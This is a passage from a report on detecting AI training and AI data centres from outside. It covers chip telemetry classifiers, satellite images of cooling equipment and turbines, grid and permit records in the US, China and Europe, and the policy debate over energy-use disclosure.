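Readings from the chips themselves make training much easier to identify. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, sampled once a second. They include power, temperature, how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, and the traffic in and out. None of them exposes the model or its data. The classifier, a random forest, combines the votes of 400 decision trees and usually judges thirty seconds of readings at a time.

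The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, including scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right on 98.2% of new runs. It missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. Accuracy was nearly the same with five seconds of readings, and it stayed above 99% on ordinary workloads when Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on a type of chip left out of its training data. Attempts to disguise training lowered the detection rate, sometimes to below half when the method was new to the classifier.

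One reading a second would blur the steps at a site meter, but it is enough for the classifier, which doesn't depend on individual steps. The classifier can, for example, compare a chip's power with its memory use, which can't be measured at the site boundary. Rahman and Tajdari also rely on a physical difference. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times the energy of running the model on it. This doesn't help outside observers, who don't know how much text the chips processed.

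The largest machines in these experiments had eight chips, so the results give little direct evidence about a job on 50,000, though the classifier did better on several chips than on one. Access is a more serious limitation. If the owner is hiding something, the readings are worthless unless the hardware prevents the owner from faking them, and Rahman and Tajdari say that their results depend on this. A monitor would need tamper-resistant readings, a secure channel for sending them and protected software at each site. These require the owner's cooperation or control over how the chips are made, and neither is available for a cluster that nobody has declared.

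For an undeclared cluster, ordinary utility data can establish that a large load exists, how big it is, and roughly when it started and stopped. The data can also make some explanations unlikely. For example, a load that stays on through every price spike is unlikely to be a cryptocurrency mine. But the data cannot establish that a load is computing, let alone training an AI model.

A grid company with a fast sensor on the site's own line can sometimes answer all three questions. If tens of megawatts rise and fall every second or so for weeks, with occasional pauses for checkpoints, training is almost the only explanation. But a flat load could result from inference, smoothing equipment, several small training runs at once or an aluminium smelter, so a grid company that finds no such pattern learns very little about whether the site trains models.

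## Substations, cooling and on-site generators seen from outside

Observers without access to a meter can still study an AI data centre from outside, because most of the equipment that brings in electricity and removes heat stands outdoors, where satellites and aircraft can photograph it. Unlike a utility's billing records, photographs can show that a building probably holds AI servers, often before it draws any power, but they can't reveal a training run.

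Epoch AI looks for a combination of a substation, rows of backup diesel generators beside the building, and cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top when seen from above. Warehouses are the buildings that most often look like data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that a big flat-roofed building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

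### The order of building

Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and add the roof and walls. Cooling units and generators mostly follow, and the owner installs the servers and switches them on last. Each stage gives an observer a different amount of warning. The table uses dates from three sites: Google's data centre in Omaha, as logged in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, Huawei's Horinger campus, and Galaxy, a campus that the Chinese company Envision is building in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* reports that Al Jazeera's open-source unit used satellite images to follow Galaxy from farmland and a small village in July 2025 to a working first phase about 15 months later.

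| What the images show | Time from then to operation |
|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | 28 months at Omaha, 20 at Horinger, about 15 at Galaxy |
| Roof complete | 6 months for Omaha's first building, 8 for its second |
| Generators in place, first fans on the cooling towers | 8 months for Omaha's third building |
| Shell complete, a few cooling towers missing | Nearly 15 months for one Horinger building |

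Some of these lead times are assumptions. Satellite images rarely show the day a building starts operating, and Epoch AI estimated when Omaha's first building started partly by adding six months to the date its roof was finished, so the six months in the table is not independent evidence of how long the last stage takes.

The substation does not always appear at the same stage of construction. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility marked a "future" 150 MW substation on a satellite image in July 2024 and was supplying power through it by May 2025. Some owners start with their own generators and connect to the grid later, so the substation appears after the servers are running. There may be no land clearing if the owner reuses an existing building. Longport, a brokerage platform summarising work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says xAI built the original 100,000-chip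 Memphis cluster in under four months. It could do that because it moved into an empty appliance factory.

Forecasts based on construction can also be too early. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, after the land had been prepared. *Colossus Илона Маска растёт на глазах* (2026) reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that Colossus 2 would grow from 0.4 GW in January 2026 to as much as 2.4 GW by the end of the year, based on how fast xAI's owner, SpaceX, was installing power equipment. In early November Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power, or roughly 1,140 to 1,320 MW with overheads. Power equipment tends to arrive before the servers that use it, so a count of transformers and turbines is closer to an upper limit on the load than to a measurement of it.

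### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment is a clue to the load. Epoch AI's cooling model begins with the type of equipment. An analyst then counts the units and measures their visible parts, such as the number of fans, the diameter of each fan and the floor area of the unit. Epoch AI fitted the relation between these measurements and cooling capacity to the published specifications of hundreds of products. The last step is:

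IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is three gallons a minute per cooling-tower ton, and a ton is 4,396 watts, so the permit implies 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

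That result supports the fan model, but it tests only the first half of the calculation. Epoch AI lists each Omaha building at 79 MW of IT power, so the rated cooling capacity is about 2.7 times that. Spare towers and a generous rating probably explain much of the gap. An analyst with only the picture would have greatly overestimated the building's load by assuming, as Epoch AI does, that cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power.

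Stargate Abilene is a better test of the final power estimate because Epoch AI has six figures for the site, some from direct reports and others from Epoch AI's own cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, with the highest 37% above the lowest. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The model's worst known failure came when Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size. Epoch AI recognised the resulting estimate of 1.5 GW as unrealistic for a building of that size. The same mistake could easily go unnoticed if it changed the estimate by only 50%, or if the analyst had no idea what to expect at the site.

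At sites where Epoch AI has another figure to compare, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates are between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, since Epoch AI says the errors were larger at first and that it then tuned the model on the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Overall, Epoch AI claims that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4, so a site it lists at 100 MW probably has between about 70 and 140 MW.

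The cooling model does not cover the standard data centre of Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI chips. The building has no obvious fans on the outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to work out from them. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images are still useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power, at least about the capacity of big sites with visible cooling. They were right about chips, which Epoch AI infers mainly from sales data.

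### Finding a site in the first place

Finding an unknown data centre is harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI usually starts its search with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched the county in free satellite images, noticed a large area of cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

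The database has grown quickly with this method. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that in November 2025 it covered about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it covered 44%, across 86 sites, and the latest figure is 46%. Epoch AI calculates the percentage by dividing the capacity at its sites by the total in its own estimates of chip sales. Both numbers are uncertain, so the interval around the percentage is wide. Coverage tripled in about a year while the world's stock of chips was itself growing fast, which suggests that much of the missing capacity was missing because nobody had looked for it yet. Epoch AI says that many sites under 100 MW, which get less press, could together hold a significant amount of computing.

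Software could help search satellite images for data centres. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tested a classifier for this task, which found every site above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones. That is encouraging for sites as big as the ones in this report, but such a test can only include sites that somebody already knew about. A search of a whole country would also have to reject a very large number of ordinary buildings. A classifier that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms for every million buildings, and a person would have to check each one. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection mostly conceptual for now and doubts that analysts can find even very large sites in images without some idea of where they are.

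Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation. Inner Mongolia covers about 1.18 million square kilometres, so imaging all of it once would cost at least about $18 million. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images, but each pixel is ten metres wide, larger than a 5.5-metre fan. An observer can use the free images to spot cleared land and new roofs, then buy sharper ones of the few places that look interesting. Cost is less of a problem for governments with their own satellites.

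### Checking owners' claims in Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite images on two sites where the owner's statements could be checked. Khazna, a Gulf data centre company, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from the day before shows the site's outline and disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, already shows fenced construction yards there.

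On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel appears to have neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It had also promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but in the April statement it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. The industry usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so an analyst could have doubted the original date without any images.

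At xAI's first Memphis site, the Federation's analyst tried to estimate power capacity from the size of substations. The utility had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two of them. A third looked about as big as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred about 150 MW, which matches the utility's announcement. The comparison was lucky in that the same utility built both large substations within about a year. The cooling method gave 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, where the published figure is 300 MW. That range is too wide to be much use on its own.

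Images taken before the roof goes on can show the layout of the foundations, which may reveal how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. After that, the outside of the building changes very little, and the Federation concludes that ordinary images are better for tracking construction than for tracking use.

### Signs that a site is running

Some features of ordinary satellite images show that a site is operating. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured ghost images that a still fan does not. Water vapour above a cooling tower and cars parked where cranes used to stand are also signs of operation. The fan images and vapour show that some of the cooling is on, but none of these signs shows how hard the servers are working.

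Thermal images could add more, because chillers, substations and exhaust stacks warm up under load. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises satellite images with 3.5-metre pixels, sharp enough to tell one substation unit from another, and says they can often reveal that a site has started up days or weeks before its owner announces it. SatVu sells the images and gives no test results. It also promises oversight "regardless of weather", although thermal cameras can't see through thick cloud. Its example is a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and mining machines give off heat just as AI chips do.

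Estimating a site's power use in megawatts from a thermal image would be difficult, because a cooling tower sheds most of its heat by evaporating water, which carries the heat away without making the tower very hot. A thermal image is probably best for yes-or-no questions, such as whether equipment is running in a building that its owner says is empty.

### Power made on site

Memphis is also the best-known case in which photographs revealed power that grid records could not, because natural gas turbines there ran the cluster directly. By the Federation's account, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but in spring 2025 photographs from a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, showed 35. When the city's mayor said that only 15 were in use, the group flew over again with a thermal camera and found at least 33 giving off heat. xAI began removing the extra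 turbines after public complaints and in July 2025 received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from that October shows 12. The Federation calls the extra turbines a clear violation, but that claim is more open to dispute than the count, because the county health department had held that temporary turbines needed no permit in their first year.

In May 2025 the utility was supplying xAI with 150 MW. The Federation gives the site's size as 200,000 chips, which would need roughly 350 to 400 MW at full load if they were all H100s, and the published capacity was 300 MW. An analyst who relied only on the utility's meter would have missed at least half of the site's eventual load.

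Generators may not be next to the data centre. xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, according to an Epoch AI entry quoted by 404 Media. Someone who searched only Tennessee's records would have found a huge data centre with no visible source for much of its power.

More American developers are building their own power plants because grid connections take too long. The Abilene site, for example, has its own gas turbines. Longport describes sites starting off the grid, connecting later, and then keeping the power station as a backup. Grid records are therefore likely to be least complete in a site's first months, when outsiders most want to know whether it has started running. Epoch AI used turbine permits to estimate the capacity of Meta's Prometheus.

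Air permits can fill part of this gap. In the United States, owners normally need one for backup diesel generators and gas turbines, and many local governments post the documents online. A permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application may also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Total backup capacity often matches the site's peak load, but many of the largest AI sites now install far less. Plans also change after a permit is issued, and an owner may install more than it allows, as happened in Memphis. Permits therefore need to be checked against images of the site.

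On-site power in China relies more on wind and sun. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, drawing on a SemiAnalysis visit in September 2026, reports that Envision is building wind farms totaling 420 MW for Galaxy, along with four-hour batteries. The first two phases should draw 240 MW. At the 35 to 40% of capacity typical of turbines in Ulanqab, the farms would average 147 to 168 MW, or 61 to 70% of the campus's needs, which fits Envision's target of more than 60%.

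If those farms feed the campus directly, the grid's meter will record an erratic load, very unlike the steady one that an AI data centre's servers draw. The campus would need nothing from the grid on a windy night, when the turbines could produce more than the full 240 MW, but would need all its power from the grid on a calm day once the batteries had run down. Images are more useful than meter readings because wind turbines are hard to hide, but the farms are about 80 km apart, so at most one can be near the campus. An analyst would have to trace the power lines to connect the farms to the campus.

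An official in Horinger told the Spanish news agency EFE that more than 85% of the electricity used by the data centres there comes from green sources, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). Green electricity does not have to come through a direct connection, and power bought from a wind farm over the public grid goes through the grid company's meters like any other.

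### Chinese sites

Epoch AI says that substations in China often sit inside plain rectangular buildings that hide the transformers, but the cables coming out still show that the building is a substation. The Federation of American Scientists also found indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates and says heat is a likely reason, so an enclosed substation is not a sign of secrecy. Enclosure does make it much harder to use the Memphis method, which compared the sizes of open-air substations.

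The lack of permits is a bigger loss. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, an entry on a campus run by the data centre company VNET, relies on satellite images, the cooling model and information about chips, with no permits. Epoch AI estimates 221 MW of IT power there and thinks the chips may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which is private and files no annual report with American regulators. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, say that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count at SemiAnalysis, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 GW. They add that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW data centre in under 12 months, which leaves less time to notice construction than at Omaha.

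The most detailed public study of a Chinese site is Epoch AI's November 2026 report on Horinger. The condensed version, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One building in the North zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour has no visible cooling equipment. The roofs in the South and West zones are crowded with cooling towers and chillers. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average and so need more cooling, which is why Cottier and Bye left the North zone out. An estimate based on the number of buildings, or on a substation's rating for the whole campus, would have included it.

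The cooling model gives 286 MW of IT capacity for the four buildings with dense cooling. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* says that Epoch AI checked this against the substation (304 MW, 6% higher) and the backup generators (230 MW, 20% lower). Epoch AI's lower figure of 170 MW for the campus leaves out a building that was not yet running and allows for empty racks.

The estimate of computing capacity is much less certain than the estimate of power. Cottier and Bye estimate 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They had to infer the chips from Huawei's sales, with a four-month lag. As a check, they note that the site would have taken about 11% of the Ascend 910C chips sold by the end of March, which is believable for one of Huawei's main campuses.

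Local officials say the data centres in the Horinger New Area have about 146,000 petaflops of AI computing capacity (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second), according to ABC Color. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus there has 160,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision and about half that at 16-bit. Chinese agencies usually count at 16-bit, and if these officials did, Huawei's campus would have a little over half of the area's total. If they counted at 8-bit, the campus would have more capacity than the whole area, so either Epoch AI's estimate or the officials' figure would be wrong.

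Foreign analysts can also use Chinese documents, though these are scarcer than American permits, or at least harder for foreigners to find. Epoch AI learned from a local government notice of a completion filing, dated around 23 September 2026, that one Horinger building was nearly ready. In July 2025 Bloomberg News used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to report that Chinese firms planned to put more than 115,000 banned Nvidia chips into data centres in the country's western deserts. A tender can specify the type of chip, which a photograph can't show. But it shows only what the buyer wanted, and a firm that can't obtain banned chips may leave the hall empty or fill it with Huawei chips.

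New substations also appear in public records. China requires an environmental assessment for those of 100 kilovolts or more, and local environment bureaus post notices of the applications online. These typically give the location, voltage and transformer capacity before construction starts. The EFE report in ABC Color describes the construction of a 220-kilovolt substation for China Mobile's data centre in Horinger, large enough to need such an assessment. The notice for a substation that serves many customers doesn't identify which of them is the data centre, so an analyst still has to match it to buildings in the images.

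## What utilities and regulators disclose in market grids

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, shows how much can be learned from a market grid's records about a site that nobody is hiding. It has 1,037 MW of IT power and gets its electricity from Indiana Michigan Power, an ordinary regulated utility.

### One campus, five records

A project begins with a connection request, which stays in the utility's files. In it, the developer states where the site will be, when it will open and the most power it could need at once. Maksimov, in *Information Is Power*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that this peak lets a utility size its equipment but doesn't show how the load will behave.

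PJM, which operates the grid in that part of Indiana, publishes a queue that lists individual power stations waiting to connect but does not include customers. A large customer's project usually becomes public when the owner of the transmission lines presents the upgrades needed to serve it at a PJM planning meeting. The slides tend to give a nearby town or substation and the expected megawatts, with a phrase like "new customer" instead of a name. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, publishes totals for its large-load requests, which passed 200,000 MW in late 2025.

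Those totals are a poor guide to what will be built. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, says that speculative and duplicate filings inflate them. For example, when the utility AEP Ohio began to require financial commitments from data centres in 2025, the requests on its books fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW.

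Outsiders can learn more from regulators' cases. In 2024 Indiana Michigan Power asked the state commission for special terms for very large customers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined the case under their own names. The settlement, which the commission approved in February 2025, applies to new sites of 70 MW or more and requires customers to pay for at least 80% of the capacity they contract for, whether or not they use it. In its evidence, the utility said its Indiana peak could rise from about 2,800 MW to more than 7,000 MW by around 2030. A reader could work out that several huge sites were coming and who probably owned them. Companies usually ask commissions to seal individual customers' contracts and load forecasts.

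Once the campus is running, PJM's hourly demand figures include its load, and anyone can download them within a day or so. PJM breaks the figures down by zone. New Carlisle's zone covers parts of seven states and has an average demand of roughly 15,000 MW. If the campus has a peak PUE of 1.2 and runs at 60 to 80% of capacity, it draws 750 to 1,000 MW, or 5 to 7% of the zone's average. That is enough to notice, but the load arrived in stages over many months, and the hourly figures can't separate it from the fast-growing data centres around Columbus, Ohio, which are in the same zone.

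Annual sales are better for this purpose because they cover one utility at a time. Indiana Michigan Power sold roughly 18 TWh a year before the campus opened, and the campus at its present size would add 6.5 to 8.7 TWh. A utility whose sales jump by a third or more has gained a very large customer, but the returns group that customer with other businesses.

| Record | Who can see it | How soon | How fine | Does it identify the customer? |
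|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request | The utility | Before construction | Peak load of the site | Yes |
| Planning notice for grid upgrades | Anyone | Often years before power flows | Megawatts near a town or substation | Rarely |
| Regulator's case | Anyone, apart from sealed parts | Usually before power flows | Terms, and forecasts for the whole utility | Sometimes |
| Hourly demand | Anyone | Hours to a day | Balancing area or zone | No |
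| Utility's sales | Anyone | About two months for a sample of utilities, the next autumn for all | Broad customer category | No |

Market grids also publish wholesale prices, which are a finer record than any of these. PJM posts a price every five minutes for thousands of points on its network, and a big new load tends to push up the price nearby. Golden and colleagues estimate that prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected PJM zone during periods of AI activity. They knew where to look, though, and a price spike at an unfamiliar point could equally come from a line out for repair or a hot afternoon.

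### A 150 MW load in Tennessee

The first xAI site in Memphis is a harder case because its grid load was much smaller. By May 2025 it was drawing 150 MW from the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, which buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). ARI's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* compares this to the use of 124,000 homes. The comparison is right only if the site draws the full 150 MW all year.

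TVA's hourly demand is published, usually within hours, as a single figure for an area that covers most of Tennessee and parts of six other states. It averages about 18,000 MW, falls to perhaps 12,000 or 13,000 MW on mild nights, and passed 35,000 MW on a January morning in 2025. The Memphis load is less than 1% of the average, and on a winter morning TVA's demand can rise by more than the Memphis load in a few minutes.

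An analyst could remove most of the effect of weather with a statistical model and compare the days before and after the load appeared. Suppose the model's error on a typical day is 2%, or 360 MW. With sixty days on each side, the uncertainty in the difference is 360 × √(2/60), or about 66 MW, so a step of 150 MW would be a little over twice the uncertainty. That is the best case, because model errors tend to run in the same direction for several days at a time. If the sixty days are worth only twenty independent ones, the uncertainty grows to 114 MW and the step is too small to detect reliably. The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows when the load appeared. Someone who searched years of data for unexplained steps would find many, most of them due to factories, mild winters or ordinary growth.

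The same load would be obvious in the local utility's figures. Memphis Light, Gas and Water sells roughly 14 TWh a year, an average of 1,600 MW. A 150 MW site running at 60 to 80% of capacity would add between 5.5 and 7.5% to that, and considerably more to sales in its business category. These figures are monthly or annual, so they would show the load well after the site had started, and they would not name the site.

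TVA's board must approve any new load above 100 MW, and it approved 150 MW for xAI in November 2024, about six months before the substation was supplying the site. Although TVA is federally owned, the board made the decision at a public meeting, where outsiders could learn the customer, location and size of the load. They could not have learned any of these from even the best grid demand data. The approval covered only grid power, so it did not reveal the gas turbines on the site.

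### What stays closed

Utilities generally keep each customer's electricity use private, and state rules often require them to. These rules rarely distinguish between a household and a 150 MW computing site. Some states also restrict the release of combined figures. Under the "15/15" test, which began in California, a utility may release a combined figure only if it covers at least 15 customers and none of them accounts for more than 15% of it. A data centre drawing 150 MW could therefore be included only in a total of at least 1,000 MW. The test protects large customers most, because a small customer's use is already hard to identify in a combined figure.

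Developers commonly ask county officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a project, and file their early applications under a code name or through a shell company. The officials may then know the buyer, the acreage and the power needed months before residents do. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to keep a newspaper from getting records of Google's water use, which it called a trade secret. The city released the records after a settlement the following year.

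Federal regulators exempt detailed engineering information about transmission equipment from public records requests if it could help someone plan an attack. Outside researchers can often get this information only by showing a need and signing a nondisclosure agreement. The exemption usually covers network models, which utilities use to calculate the flow on each line. These models would be among the best tools for finding unexplained loads.

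Companies could fill the gap themselves, but few do. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of thirteen major operators of AI data centres. Only Google had published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the company. Amazon's total, for instance, can include grocery stores and warehouses. Meta has also listed annual electricity use for each campus.

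### From the mining survey to the data centre survey

In 2024 EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, tried to collect site-level figures from bitcoin miners, but the effort failed within weeks. EIA argued that a jump in the price of bitcoin and a cold winter could strain the grid, and asked the White House budget office for emergency clearance, which avoids the usual months of public comment. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024) gives 26 January as the approval date. Miners who did not answer risked fines of more than $10,000 a day. By 9 February the agency was asking for comments on extending the survey beyond the emergency period.

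On 22 February the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in federal court in Texas. They argued that there was no emergency and that the answers would expose confidential business information. The judge temporarily blocked the survey the next day. About a week later EIA agreed to drop it, destroy the answers it had received and start again with ordinary notice and comment. EIA lost because it had skipped notice and comment, and the court never decided whether the government may ask miners how much power they use.

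The agency is moving more slowly with data centres. It had little to build on. *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) explains that EIA's survey of commercial buildings puts data centres under "Other". In the voluntary pilots that began in March 2026, EIA asked each of 196 companies about at least one site. According to EIA's letter, its administrator told senators that a second round would cover at least three more states.

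EIA's 27 November proposal for an annual survey, Form EIA-872, is open for comment until 26 January 2027. Voltgrid News reports that EIA expects 1,400 responses taking a total of 12,200 hours, or less than nine hours each, and that the notice doesn't list the questions. The survey would run in 2027 and collect figures for 2026. According to 商傳媒, a campus whose buildings share power and cooling counts as one facility, so a single response could cover New Carlisle.

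The confidentiality statute that limits EIA to publishing aggregates also requires agencies to use data collected under it only for statistics. EIA couldn't pass a company's survey response to a regulator, a prosecutor or an arms control inspector without the company's consent. If an AI agreement required information about individual American clusters, the government would have to collect it under another law.

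The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act adds computing sites to Form 861. It would also make utilities report their electricity sales to data centres separately, according to a Senate fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). EIA already publishes the form's results for each utility. If it publishes the new category in the same way, a small utility with one giant customer will in effect disclose that customer's use. EIA could withhold such figures, and it will probably face pressure to do so.

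### Texas and other states

Texas collects more information about large electricity customers than any other state, but little of it has to be made public. A 2025 law requires new customers of 75 MW or more to tell the utility whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state and to describe their backup generators. The answers go to the utility and ERCOT, and the information about similar requests helps ERCOT remove duplicates from its forecasts.

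ERCOT's later audit asked much broader questions, and developers can let it publish either all of their individual answers or none. KEDT reports that a developer can't, for example, release its energy use but withhold its noise levels. ERCOT plans to release consenting developers' answers in January 2027. The state's governor-elect has promised a moratorium on data centres, and lawmakers have filed several bills to restrict them, so developers have reasons other than protecting trade secrets to refuse.

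Other states get better data as a by-product of their pricing rules. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that puts customers above 20 MW in a separate class, so that households don't pay for the grid upgrades those customers need. Virginia's regulators approved a class for customers of 25 MW or more, starting in 2027. A utility with a separate class has to calculate that class's sales, and regulators examine the figures in public when they set rates. The total covers a handful of very large customers, which is much narrower than "commercial", but it doesn't identify which of them run AI.

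### Estimating what 403 sites use

Researchers have to gather or estimate what remains unpublished. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), the Harvard-led study behind the 82 TWh figure, began with 675 sites from a commercial data provider. The provider had power capacities for 397 of them and floor areas for 392. After checking the sites against satellite images and maps, the team kept 403 and used a machine-learning model to estimate the capacity of the remaining six.

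Those sites have a combined capacity of about 16,000 MW and would use 141 TWh a year if they all ran at full capacity. The study's total depends on the assumed average load. It is 68 TWh at 48% of capacity, 82 TWh at 58%, 93 TWh at 66.3% and 99 TWh at 70%. The highest total is nearly 50% above the lowest, and the whole difference comes from uncertainty about how hard the sites run. Each site's electricity supplier could work out the actual average load from its bills.

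If the 272 missing sites were as big and busy as the others, the full set would use about 137 TWh. The International Energy Agency's estimates imply only about 120 TWh for all American sites of this type, so the missing ones are probably smaller. The team also couldn't separate AI from other computing, because nobody publishes what each site does. Guidi and colleagues say their method may miss power that customers generate for themselves, and TechRadar's *So much for green AI* says the study leaves out sites running on their own off-grid gas.

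Oregon's figures allow a partial check of the study. The study's sites used the equivalent of 18.6% of the electricity sold in the state in 2024, according to Grist, while consultants who reported to the state put data centres' share at about 23% in 2025, up from 3% in 2015. Raising the assumed load from 58% to 70% would by itself lift the study's figure to 22.4%. Adding the sites that the study left out would also raise it, and a year's growth accounts for some of the gap. The published numbers aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

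Carbon figures based on the same electricity estimate changed much more. The preprint attributes about 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the sites in its central case, while TechRadar reports 25.7 million for the version released in November, with the same range of electricity use. At 82 TWh, the sites' emissions per kilowatt-hour would be well above the national average using the preprint's figure and below it using TechRadar's.

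### Europe

The European Union already requires what EIA is proposing. Under its 2023 energy efficiency law and a 2024 regulation, data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power, half of EIA's threshold, must report every year on their energy use, capacity, cooling, water and other matters. The EU collects the reports in a database and publishes totals for each country and for the EU as a whole, but keeps individual sites' reports confidential. The law exempts data centres used for defence or civil protection. Well under half of the expected sites reported in the first round, so the early totals are too low.

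European market rules can occasionally make information about a single customer public. Companies that trade wholesale electricity must announce events that could move prices, including large outages at sites that consume power, and aluminium smelters in the Nordic market post such notices under their own names. The rules treat a customer able to use more than 600 GWh a year, about 68 MW around the clock, as a market participant. A large training cluster would exceed that threshold but might never post a notice, because data centres seldom shut down and their suppliers may do the trading.

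Ireland has the clearest figures. Its Central Statistics Office publishes data centres' quarterly electricity use, based on meter readings rather than models. Data centres used 6,969 GWh in 2024, or 22% of the country's metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015. The office can use meter readings because one company runs the distribution network and another runs the transmission network, so their two lists of meters cover every customer. An American agency would need data from about 3,000 companies.

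A cluster the size of xAI's Memphis load would stand out in Ireland. Irish data centres averaged about 790 MW in 2024, so a new 150 MW site running at 60 to 80% of capacity would add 11 to 15%, about as much as the whole sector grew that year. An analyst would see the jump within a few months but would need other evidence to tell one new cluster from three ordinary data centres. The statistics office does not publish site figures, and because the country has few large sites, it has to take care that its regional totals don't reveal them.

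### The argument over disclosure

ARI's case for more disclosure is mainly about running the grid. Grid operators who can't predict a data centre's load keep extra power stations in reserve, and other customers pay for them. Maksimov compares the present to 1973, when an oil embargo caught the US government without reliable energy statistics and Congress responded by creating the agencies that became EIA. She wants Congress to make the EIA survey mandatory, because an administrator's promise can lapse when the administrator's priorities or budget change. *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, adds that regulators need the data to hold technology companies to their promises to pay their share of grid costs.

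These proposals wouldn't make data on individual sites public. Maksimov would let EIA anonymise and combine the answers, and ARI suggests that a third party do so before publication. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that goes further. H.R. 9183 would make every AI data centre above 50 MW report its environmental impact to the EPA each year, and the EPA would post the reports online, except for confidential commercial information. Companies could use that exception to withhold their electricity figures, which they already call proprietary. The bill has been in committee since June, though Democrats take over the House in January.

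ITIF thinks total electricity use is the wrong thing to measure. It cites projections in which data centres account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030, and argues that consumption matters only if it causes a specific harm, such as higher bills or blackouts. It wants federal agencies to develop measures of energy per unit of useful work, tested on standard tasks and hardware so that companies needn't reveal their models or training data. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI is wasteful, but it doesn't help a utility plan a substation, which has to carry the full load however efficiently the power is used.

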